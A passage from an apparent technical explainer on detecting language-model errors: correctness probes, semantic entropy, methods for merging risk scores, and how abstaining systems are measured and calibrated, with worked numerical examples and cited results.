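| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 85% | 98% |
| SciQ (science) | 55% | 94% |
| PopQA (facts about less-known subjects) | 95% | 97% |

Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. The comparison somewhat favours them, because Srey and colleagues also tested the probes against the judge's labels. The agreement with a person is better evidence, and on SciQ it leaves little doubt that the judge labels answers better than ROUGE-L, which was not much better than chance. But judge models also fail. The same judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked every claim in a sample of longer texts about books as true.

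Labels can also go wrong before grading, when a token limit cuts answers off. When Kirin tested a small reasoning model on school maths problems with a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the original "wrong" labels therefore came from the model running out of tokens, and a probe trained on them would partly learn to predict long solutions.

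The prompt also affects how well a probe works, because it changes the hidden states. Srey and colleagues had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B answer multiple-choice questions with no reasoning, with one sentence of reasoning first, or with full step-by-step reasoning first. The probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning, even though the models' answers were no less accurate. Full reasoning recovered some of the loss. Srey and colleagues suggest that a single sentence adds stock phrases but little information about correctness. But on a set of harder maths problems, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' performance.

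Small differences in these comparisons of prompts and labels could easily be due to chance, because each question set had about 200 test answers and Srey and colleagues ran most experiments only once.

### Truth or recall?

A high AUROC shows that hidden states contain a signal that correlates with correctness. That signal might reflect truth or how much training data the model had on the subject. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested their probe on Mistral-7B's answers about the birth years of notable people, the highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model put ten years too late. All three are famous, so the probe may have been responding to fame.

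*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu, it is probably using a real association, because his name and Chicago often occur together. If it names a birthplace for someone it has hardly encountered, it has no association to use, so its answer is closer to a guess. If this is right, a probe should catch the guess but miss the error about Obama.

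To test this, Cheang and colleagues turned facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates from the database Wikidata into 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Llama-3-8B got 3,506 right and Mistral-7B got 3,354 right.

They then divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name. For each prompt, they blocked later tokens from attending to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two distributions move apart. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated.

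For each kind of error, probes were trained on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested on 200 of each, with five random splits. The table gives the average AUROCs for two of these probes, along with token probability and a separate test of agreement between samples.

| Detector | Associated errors, Llama | Unassociated errors, Llama | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
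|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All the detectors did well on unassociated errors and much worse on associated ones. Consistent with this, from the middle layers onward, the hidden states for associated errors overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

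Part of the contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors resemble correct answers in that respect by definition. The hidden-state probes still provide some independent evidence, because the sorting did not use their scores. The AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance, so hidden states contain some information besides recall that separates associated errors from correct answers, though too little for dependable abstention.

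Most of the probe's success on unassociated errors could come from detecting that the person is obscure. For Llama, the person's monthly Wikipedia page views separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe, even though page views contain no information about the model or its answer.

Associated errors make up a larger share of errors on popular subjects. For the most-viewed people, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. For the least-viewed people, about one in a hundred errors was associated. A system that mostly answers questions about well-known subjects would make more of the errors that probes tend to miss. These figures come from two small models and four types of fact, so the proportions could be very different for other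 models or types of fact.

### Question difficulty or answer correctness?

A probe might detect only that a question is hard, for example because its subject is obscure, and nothing about whether a particular answer is correct. The direct test is to sample several answers to the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant, and check whether the probe ranks the right ones above the wrong ones.

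Kirin ran this test on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were logic puzzles that list some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. An earlier version of the experiment gave the probe all the text before the line with the final answer. An audit found that 56% of the answers stated the correct conclusion in that text, so the probe may have been checking a finished answer. Kirin therefore limited the probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning and left out answers that had already stated a conclusion.

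Across questions, this probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. But prompt length and the number of logical steps in the proof together gave 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and compared the probe with a baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about the puzzle. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681 and the probe had 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true improvement could be zero.

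The probe seems to measure more than a question's difficulty. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it gave the right answer a better score 74% of the time (confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain this gap because both answers in each pair were to the same puzzle.

The probe may still have picked up signs that the model was rushing, rather than truth. In most pairs the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier, and in those pairs the probe was right 76% of the time. In the rest it was right 52% of the time, about as good as guessing. The signs of rushing were also visible in the text, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75% of the pairs.

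The result also hasn't held up elsewhere so far. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on school maths problems and in 57% on a sibling model, but both confidence intervals include 50%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as fixing software. Early in a run, hidden-state probes and other predictors could only weakly distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. These results probably understate how well a probe could do on finished answers, because a finished answer contains more information than the start of a solution.

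### Why probes can separate answers with zero entropy

Tan and colleagues' probes, described in the previous section, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on errors that the model repeated in every sample. Cheang and colleagues got only 0.63 to 0.69 on associated errors. The gap may be due to differences between the two groups of errors, or to the variety of the questions. Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions on many topics, so their probes could learn which topics the model gets wrong. Cheang and colleagues' questions covered only four types of fact about people, so their probes had fewer differences between topics to learn from.

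The text of a question can reveal a lot about whether a model will answer it correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on a separate model's embeddings of the question text alone. On TriviaQA, it beat their probe for five of the six models, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.85 against the probe's 0.73 to 0.83, but it did worse than the probe on most other question sets. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, which was a fitted logistic regression, while the probe was only a difference of means. Even so, it shows that a score can do well on a broad set of questions without using the model's activations.

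A made-up example shows how far this can go. Suppose the 72 questions with zero entropy in the previous section's example were of two kinds:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 36 | 4 |
| Film credits | 12 | 20 |

A probe that detects only the topic could give every film question a higher risk score than every geography question. Its AUROC on these 72 questions would be 0.79, within the range of Tan and colleagues' results. If the system answered only the 40 geography questions, it would get 4 wrong, an error rate of 10%, compared with 33% for semantic entropy alone.

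So a probe can be useful for abstention even if it contains no information about whether a particular answer is true. But the system withholds 12 correct answers about films and still gives 4 wrong answers about geography, and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones within either topic. In an application that receives only questions about film credits, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5.

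## How are the two signals merged into one score?

Merging an entropy score with a correctness probe helps when the two make different mistakes. The 100 made-up questions used earlier can illustrate this, with the probe that detected only the topic and rated geography questions as safer than questions about film credits. Suppose the 28 questions whose samples formed two or more clusters divide evenly between the topics:

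| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, geography | 36 | 4 | 10% |
| One cluster, film credits | 12 | 20 | 63% |
| Two or more clusters, geography | 6 | 8 | 57% |
| Two or more clusters, film credits | 6 | 8 | 57% |

A system that uses only semantic entropy answers the 72 single-cluster questions and gets 33% wrong. One that uses only the probe answers the 54 geography questions and gets 22% wrong. Answering only the 40 questions that pass both tests lowers the error rate to 10%. A stricter threshold on either score alone could not match this, because all the questions that pass its test have the same score.

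Real scores also overlap only partly. *Efficient and Effective Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Xiong, Santilli et al., 2024) compared uncertainty methods across six datasets, six models and two prompt styles. Probes did well mainly on mathematical reasoning and truthfulness benchmarks, while methods that sample several answers had a clear advantage only on knowledge questions. In over 65% of settings, sampling improved AUROC by at most 0.02 over methods that need a single answer. The methods' scores were only moderately correlated, and a simple combination of low-compute, single-answer features matched or beat the best individual methods.

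Phillips and colleagues found similar correlations between semantic entropy and their correctness probe, ranging from 0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA across the four models they tested. These are Spearman correlations, which compare how two scores rank the same questions. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The second score also has to contain information about errors that the first one lacks. A low correlation doesn't show this, because random numbers would also be uncorrelated with entropy. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this for a new score in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*. They randomly switched off some of a layer's attention heads, the parallel units that draw information from earlier tokens, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then predicted this fragility score from the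 answer's probability and entropy, and checked whether the part they couldn't predict still detected errors.

When the model answered from a passage, the unpredicted part had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA without a passage, the two values were 0.49 and 0.51. So the score added some information about errors only when the model had a passage.

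### A logistic regression on two scores

Phillips and colleagues merge the scores with a logistic regression that has only two inputs. One is the entropy score, u_ent. The other is the probe's estimate that the answer is wrong, u_pc = 1 − P(right). The combiner calculates

z = b + w₁u_ent + w₂u_pc

r = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where r is the merged risk score. Training uses graded answers, labeled 1 if wrong and 0 if right, to find the two weights and the constant b.

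Suppose b is −2, w₁ is 1.5 and w₂ is 3. These weights are only illustrative. Three questions would then get the following scores:

| Question | Semantic entropy | Probe's P(right) | z | Merged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The merged score separates A, B and C, while semantic entropy alone can't separate A from B and the probe alone can't separate A from C. With a threshold of 0.20, the system would answer only A.

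The weights determine how much a good value on one score can make up for a bad value on the other. With these weights and a threshold of 0.20, the model answers a question with zero entropy only if the probe's P(right) is at least 0.80. If one of the ten sampled answers disagrees with the rest, the entropy is 0.33 and P(right) has to be at least 0.96.

The two inputs have different scales, so the probe's larger weight doesn't mean that it matters more. With ten samples, semantic entropy can reach 2.30 and add as much as 3.5 to z. The input from the probe can't exceed 1, so it adds at most 3.

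The inputs also determine whether the merged score describes the question or the answer. The probe in these experiments uses the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins, so it describes only the question, as do semantic entropy and the semantic entropy probe (SEP). Phillips and colleagues combined the probe with three entropy scores, and only one of them, sequence NLL, can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

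Logistic regression adds a fixed amount of risk for each unit of entropy, whatever the probe's score. A small neural network could learn more complicated rules, such as ignoring the probe when the entropy is high. Phillips and colleagues tried one and found no consistent advantage. On TriviaQA and BioASQ, the AUROCs of the two combiners differed by at most 0.013. On MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions, logistic regression did better in all twelve comparisons, by up to 0.089.

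### Why the combiner can give the probe too much weight

The combiner should be trained on questions that the probe has not seen, even though reusing the probe's training questions is easier. The probe can partly memorise which answers to its training questions were right, so its scores are more accurate on those questions than on new ones. A combiner trained on the same questions would therefore rely too much on the probe and give too little weight to the entropy score.

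Suppose this changes the weights in the example to b = −3, w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 6. Question C, whose samples disagree, now gets a risk of 0.10, and question A gets 0.08. With a threshold of 0.20, the system answers C as well, and C's high entropy score has almost no effect.

The remedy is to train the combiner on out-of-fold predictions, which are scores for questions that the probe was not trained on. David Wolpert described the general approach in 1992 and called it stacked generalization. With five folds, it works as follows:

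1. Divide the training questions into five equal parts.
2. Train a probe on four parts and use it to score the questions in the fifth.
3. Repeat this until every part has had its turn, so that each question has a score from a probe trained without it.
4. Fit the combiner to these scores and the entropy scores.
5. Train a final probe on all the training questions, and use it with the combiner on new questions.

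The choice of layer belongs inside step 2, because using the fifth part's labels to choose it would leak some information about them. This procedure needs no extra labels, and training a few more logistic regressions takes very little compute. A simpler option is to set aside separate questions for the combiner, but this leaves fewer for the probe.

Semantic entropy and sequence NLL don't need this treatment because they involve no training on labels, but a SEP does because it can memorise its training labels.

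Kim and colleagues used out-of-fold predictions when they tested whether their fragility score added information. Phillips and colleagues trained their combiner without them, on the same 700 questions as the probe. They acknowledge that this causes an optimistic bias, but call it mild and say that strong regularisation reduces it without removing it.

A rough calculation suggests the bias could be larger. In an idealised case, each hidden state has 2,560 rescaled numbers and the hidden states of different questions have nothing in common. At the regularisation setting Phillips and colleagues report, the probe would then give a probability of about 98% to the recorded label of every training question, even if the labels were random. Real hidden states have a lot in common, which makes memorising harder, so the actual figure is probably lower.

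One of their results looks like an effect of this bias. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, the AUROC was 0.772 for semantic entropy alone, 0.569 for the probe alone, and only 0.628 for the merged score. Giving the probe a weight of zero would have kept the AUROC at 0.772. The test set had only 150 questions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the combiner evidently gave the weaker score too much weight.

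### Merging scores through an API

Some methods need only the text of several answers and their token probabilities. They replace the probe with token-based scores, so they merge two kinds of output uncertainty.

Using different scores for different questions might help, because a single set of weights can miss a signal that matters only for some of them. Kim and colleagues found that adding their fragility score to a logistic regression on answer probability and entropy left the overall curve of selective risk against coverage unchanged. But the score was useful among answers to which the model gave a high probability. On BabiQA, a set of questions about very short stories, 16.0% of these confident answers were wrong. Withholding the most fragile half lowered the error rate among the rest to 5.6%, compared with 9.2% when withholding the half with the highest entropy.

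Pawar and colleagues built a gated score that switches according to the number of clusters:

score = semantic entropy, if the answers form two or more clusters

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·f + b))), if the answers form one cluster

Here f is a list of features calculated from the token probabilities of all the sampled answers, such as their averages, spreads and extremes. The formula uses the classifier only when semantic entropy is zero. However, its two lines use different scales, because entropy is not a probability of error. If one of ten answers differs in meaning from the rest, the entropy is 0.33, so under a single threshold the question counts as safer than a question whose answers all fall in one cluster but whose estimated chance of error is 40%. Setting a separate threshold for each case would avoid this.

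Pawar and colleagues also tested a stacked classifier, which uses both kinds of information for every question. It combines the token features, a semantic entropy score and the number of clusters into one list, compresses the list to fewer numbers, and fits a regularised logistic regression. Memorised labels are less of a problem for this classifier than for a combiner that takes a probe's score as input, because none of its inputs come from a model already trained on the same labels.

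CoCoA, the method introduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025), doesn't need labels to merge its scores. A token-based score shows how probable one answer is, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over other answers. CoCoA therefore multiplies the uncertainty of the answer shown to the user, u(y), by its average difference in meaning from K sampled answers:

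score = u(y) × [(1 − s(y, y₁)) + … + (1 − s(y, y_K))] / K

where s(y, y_k) is the similarity between the answer shown and sample k. In the painting crew example, the ten samples gave one name seven times, another twice and a third once. Let s be 1 for the same name and 0 for a different one, and let u(y) be 0.57. If the system shows the most common name, the average difference is 0.3 and the score is 0.17. If it shows the name that came up only once, the average difference is 0.9 and the score is 0.51, assuming the same u(y). Semantic entropy would be 0.80 in both cases.

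The CoCoA score is a product, so it is low whenever either factor is low. If every sample matches the answer exactly, the score is zero, however low the token probabilities are. Similarity measures that detect small differences in wording usually keep the score slightly above zero, but a wrong answer that the model repeats with high probability will still get a very low uncertainty score. In the logistic regression, by contrast, a probe output that indicates a likely error can raise the risk even when the entropy is zero.

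The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4. The token score combines the average entropy of the token probabilities with how much the model's confidence varies between samples. The gated and stacked columns show the versions that correct semantic entropy for meanings missing from a small sample, and the CoCoA column shows the version that doesn't adjust for length.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy alone | Token score alone | Gated | Stacked | CoCoA |
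|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA Omni Finance | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| AmbigQA | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Long-Text QA | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cheque Generation | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

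All three merged scores had a higher average than semantic entropy alone, but none beat the token score alone. Semantic entropy was close to chance on most of these datasets, so it added little. The gated score fell below chance on the financial summaries and on Long-Text QA. These datasets had only 171 and 30 questions, and the classifier may have learned patterns that didn't hold for new questions.

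Merging looked better with the other models. The gated and stacked classifiers led on four of seven datasets for GPT-4.1-mini, three of seven for GPT-5.1 and four of five for Llama 3.3 70B. CoCoA had the highest AUROC on AmbigQA for all four models. GPT-5.4's API returned only one candidate token's probability at each position instead of the five requested, so the token-based methods had less information. The rankings are also uncertain, because the best method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one competitor's on every dataset.

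### Merging inside the probe

A system with access to activations can merge the signals before any classifier produces a score. Srey and colleagues join the internal features and the output probabilities into one list, f = f_internal ⊕ f_output, where ⊕ means placing one list after the other, and train a single logistic regression on it. This avoids the problem of training a separate combiner on memorised probe scores.

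Features that were already strong gained little from being combined with others. A probe on attention weights had an average AUROC of 0.812, and adding the average probability of the most likely token raised it to 0.820. Weak features gained much more. Two measures of how much the hidden states vary between layers had AUROCs of 0.515 and 0.529 on their own, and output entropy had 0.583, but a probe on all three reached 0.756. Features can be informative together even if each is nearly useless alone, for example when errors show up in the difference between two numbers that otherwise rise and fall together.

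Joining the lists puts the shorter one at a disadvantage when the other is much longer. A signal spread over thousands of hidden-state numbers needs only a small weight on each. An entropy score is a single number, so it needs a larger weight to have the same influence, and regularisation penalises that weight more. A separate combiner avoids this imbalance because it first reduces the hidden state to one number.

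### Adding a second model

Both signals can miss an error that the model makes consistently, but another model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Their cross-model probe therefore gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The merged score is

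score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M is the error score from the original model's probe and s_V is the one from the verifier's probe. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the one that worked best on validation questions.

When the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, this raised the AUROC on errors that the model repeated in every sample from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The gain was 0.015–0.082, depending on the model and dataset.

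Some of this improvement comes from using a better model rather than from merging. Tan and colleagues tested four verifiers on errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated on SciQ. The original model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Merged | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
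| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the merged score did not use the original model's hidden states. The two small verifiers are better evidence for merging, because adding either of their probes improved the result even though both were slightly worse than the original probe on their own. Llama-3.2-3B helped more than Qwen2.5-3B, perhaps because it comes from a different model family and makes different mistakes.

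A verifier also lets an operator use probes with a model available only through an API, because the operator can run the verifier on their own machines and give it the text of the question and answer. Srey and colleagues found that features from a separate model could work about as well as those from the model that wrote the text, and sometimes better. But the results varied with the choice of model and feature, so an operator would have to test each pairing.

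### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work for each question | Graded answers needed to merge the scores | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe with sequence NLL | Almost none | Yes | Hidden states and token probabilities |
| Correctness probe with SEP | Almost none | Yes | Hidden states |
| Correctness probe with semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers, compared by meaning | Yes | Hidden states |
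| Gated or stacked classifier | Ten sampled answers, compared by meaning | Yes | API with token probabilities |
| CoCoA | Ten sampled answers, compared by meaning | No | API with token probabilities |
| Internal features joined with output probabilities | Almost none | Yes | Activations and token probabilities |
| Cross-model probe | The verifier processes the question and answer once | Yes | Hidden states of both models |

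CoCoA still needs graded answers to set a threshold for a target error rate.

Phillips and colleagues state that their gains require no computation beyond a single forward pass (one run of the model). This is true when they combine the probe with sequence NLL or a SEP, but combining it with semantic entropy requires ten sampled answers and a second model to compare them. Only the SEP version can abstain before the model writes anything, because both of its inputs come from the end of the question.

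Sampling may take less time than the number of answers suggests. Kim and colleagues timed Qwen3-4B on two datasets. On CoQA, a set of conversations about a passage, it took 4.14 seconds per question to produce one answer with its probability and 8.73 seconds to compute semantic entropy from ten samples. On SQuAD, the times were 0.75 and 2.16 seconds. Semantic entropy therefore took about two to three times as long, while Kossen and colleagues estimated that it requires five to ten times as much computation. The difference is probably because a graphics processor can generate several samples at once, which saves time but not necessarily computation.

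## How is an abstaining system measured, and can its error rate be guaranteed?

Two risk scores can have the same AUROC but let a system answer very different numbers of questions at the same error tolerance. For example, suppose a model answers ten questions, gets three wrong, and the answers are sorted from lowest risk score to highest. Score A puts the wrong answers at ranks 2, 8 and 10, and score B puts them at ranks 5, 6 and 9. There are 21 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and under both scores the wrong answer has the higher risk in 14 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. But a user who tolerates no errors can get only one answer with score A and four with score B.

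### The risk-coverage curve

To see the difference, answer only the lowest-risk question, then the two lowest, and so on, and note the share of wrong answers each time:

| Questions answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| Score B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 30% |
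| Perfect score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 22% | 30% |

Each row gives the values of a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the row, and lower is better. AURC is 0.237 for score A, 0.170 for score B and 0.065 for a perfect score, which puts all three wrong answers last.

AURC penalises an early error much more than a late one, because it stays in the total at every later step. The wrong answer at rank 2 adds (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10)/10, or 0.193, which is most of score A's total, while the one at rank 10 adds only 0.01. AUROC, by contrast, changes by 1/21 when a wrong answer moves past one right answer, wherever in the ranking this happens.

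A score with a lower AURC isn't better for every user, though. If a user tolerates an error rate of up to 15%, the system can answer seven questions with score A but only four with score B.

AURC also depends on how often the model is wrong in the first place. Even a perfect score has a high AURC if most answers are wrong, since it runs out of right answers early. E-AURC, the excess AURC, removes this part by subtracting the AURC of a perfect score:

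E-AURC = AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking

This gives 0.172 for score A and 0.106 for score B. With many questions and an overall error rate p, the perfect ranking has no errors until coverage reaches 1 − p. After that, its selective risk at coverage c is 1 − (1 − p)/c. The area under this curve is

p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

using natural logarithms. For p = 0.3 the area is 0.05, and for p = 0.8 it is 0.48. A score that ranks questions at random has an AURC of about p, so its E-AURC is −(1 − p) log(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is 0.3 and 0.32 when p is 0.8. An E-AURC of 0.25 is therefore useless in the first case but somewhat better than guessing in the second, so comparisons between question sets need some care.

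The results in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) show how much real curves differ. The risk score was based on the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers. Jais is a model built for Arabic and English. The last two columns are calculated from the reported error rates and AURCs using the formulas above.

| Model and language | Errors, answering all | Errors, answering 60% | Errors, answering 20% | AURC | E-AURC | E-AURC of a random ranking |
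|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 43.9% | 30.8% | 9.8% | 0.249 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57.0% | 49.3% | 35.4% | 0.440 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Jais, English | 63.1% | 59.0% | 44.8% | 0.529 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Jais, Arabic | 69.2% | 65.8% | 54.3% | 0.616 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Abstaining on four fifths of the questions brought Qwen's error rate in English below 10%, but in Arabic more than a third of its most confident answers were still wrong. About half of the difference between its two AURCs comes from its higher error rate in Arabic, and the other half comes from a worse ranking. The Arabic and English questions were different, so the language may not be the only cause.

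When many questions have the same score, the curve can't start near zero coverage. In the earlier example, where 72 of 100 questions had a semantic entropy of 0, it starts at 72% coverage and 33% risk. A program that sorts the questions will still put the tied ones in some order and compute a risk for one answer, two answers and so on, so the AURC includes coverage levels below 72% that no operator can choose. Phillips and colleagues use the term "risk floor" for an error rate that a curve does not get below except at trivial coverage.

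### Target calibration error

An operator uses one threshold, not the whole curve, and wants to know whether a system tuned to make 10% errors really makes about 10%. Phillips and colleagues measure this with the target calibration error, TCE. They tune the threshold to a target error rate α on one set of questions and measure the selective risk R_test(α) on another. They repeat this for a range of targets, from 5% to 30%, and average the gaps:

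TCE = average over α of |R_test(α) − α|

Suppose a system tuned to target error rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% has actual error rates of 9%, 12%, 19% and 30%. The gaps are 4, 2, 1 and 0 percentage points, which average to a TCE of 0.0175. Because the formula ignores the direction of the gap, a system tuned to 20% gets the same penalty for a 12% error rate as for a 28% one, even though only the higher rate would be dangerous in a hospital.

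The more common measure is expected calibration error, ECE, which compares predicted probabilities with what happens. It sorts the questions into B groups by predicted risk, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If group j has n_j of the n questions, an average predicted risk of r_j and an actual error rate of e_j, then

ECE = (n₁/n)|e₁ − r₁| + … + (n_B/n)|e_B − r_B|

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful for abstention. If a model gets 30% of its answers wrong, a score of 0.30 for every question has an ECE of 0 but can't separate wrong answers from right ones. A high ECE can also be harmless. Halving every score would give a well-calibrated system a high ECE, but the tuned threshold would halve too, so the system would answer the same questions. ECE also can't be applied directly to semantic entropy, which isn't a probability, and it counts calibration errors among high-risk questions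 that the system would never answer. Phillips and colleagues chose TCE to test how well a system controls its error rate at specific targets.

TCE is undefined when a system answers nothing, because the selective risk is then 0/0. This can easily happen at strict targets, where there may be no threshold that keeps the error rate low enough. In that case, Phillips and colleagues substitute the base error rate, the share of wrong answers if the model answers everything. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers wrong and the system abstains from everything at all targets between 5% and 30%. The average target is 17.5%, so TCE is 0.80 − 0.175 = 0.625, although the system never gave a wrong answer. For a model that gets 30% wrong, the same behaviour gives a TCE of 0.125.

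With this substitution, a system that never answers gets the same TCE as one that answers everything regardless of the target, so a large value could mean either. This makes it hard to interpret the TCE of 0.657 that Phillips and colleagues report for six of the seven scores they tested for Gemma 3 4B on MedicalQA. They write in a note to their results that they report the base error rate when a system answers nothing at any target. But that rate was about 0.827, so 0.657 is probably the average gap between it and the targets. They acknowledge that the substitution penalises complete abstention less than some alternatives would. Reporting coverage at each target would show whether a system had answered everything or nothing.

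### Tuning the threshold

The usual rule is to choose the largest threshold that meets the target error rate on the held-back calibration questions. As the threshold is loosened, the error rate can rise or fall, because each additional right answer lowers it and each additional wrong one raises it. With score A and a target of 25%, the error rate is over the target with two or three answers, within it with four to nine, and over it again with ten. Applying the rule therefore means checking every threshold, and here it gives the one at which the system answers nine questions.

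The error rate on the calibration questions is only an estimate of the true error rate. Phillips and colleagues had 1,000 questions per dataset and used 15%, about 150, for calibration. At a strict target, the system might answer only 45 of those. If 2 of the 45 answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 4.4%, which meets a target of 5%.

But a system with a much higher true error rate could also get only 2 of 45 wrong by luck. To see how high the rate could be, look for the value of b at which 2 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. In general, for k errors among n answers, the upper bound b is the solution of

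P(at most k errors in n answers, if each is wrong with probability b) = δ

where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For 2 errors in 45 answers and δ = 0.05, b is about 13%, so the data don't rule out an error rate more than twice the target. If the calibration set were ten times larger and the system got 20 of 450 answers wrong, the observed rate would be the same but the bound would be about 6.4%.

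A small sample can't establish a low error rate, even if every answer in it is right. With no errors in n answers, the equation becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. Twenty-five right answers in a row give a bound of 11.3%. Establishing an error rate below 10% takes 29 right answers in a row, and below 5% takes 59. Salem and colleagues encountered this limit when they calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With a 10% target and 25 calibration questions, the system couldn't answer any test questions. With 50 it answered 28% of them, and with 500 it answered 70%.

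Sampling error affects TCE too. If a system's true error rate is 10% and it answers 45 test questions, the measured rate will typically be off by three or four percentage points, so a TCE of 0.03 could be mostly noise.

### Correcting for the number of thresholds tried

A confidence bound that is valid for one threshold isn't enough if the operator tries many and keeps the best. Each bound has a 5% chance (δ) of being too low. With ten thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 50%, and choosing the loosest threshold that passes tends to favor one that passed by luck. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds tried.

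This correction raises the upper bound substantially when the sample is small. For 2 errors in 45 answers, the bound is 13% for a single threshold, 18.5% when corrected for 8 thresholds, and about 25% when corrected for 150 thresholds, one for each calibration question.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search to reduce the number of thresholds tested. The algorithm sorts the m calibration examples by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the target, it lowers the threshold to answer more examples. Otherwise, it raises the threshold to answer fewer. The search takes about log₂ m steps, which is 8 for 150 examples and 13 for 5,000, so each bound uses δ divided by the number of steps.

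They tested it on image classifiers, with δ set to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network got about 6.5% wrong when it classified every image. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and about 5,000 others to test it:

| Target error rate | Test error rate | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.61% | 89.7% |
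| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

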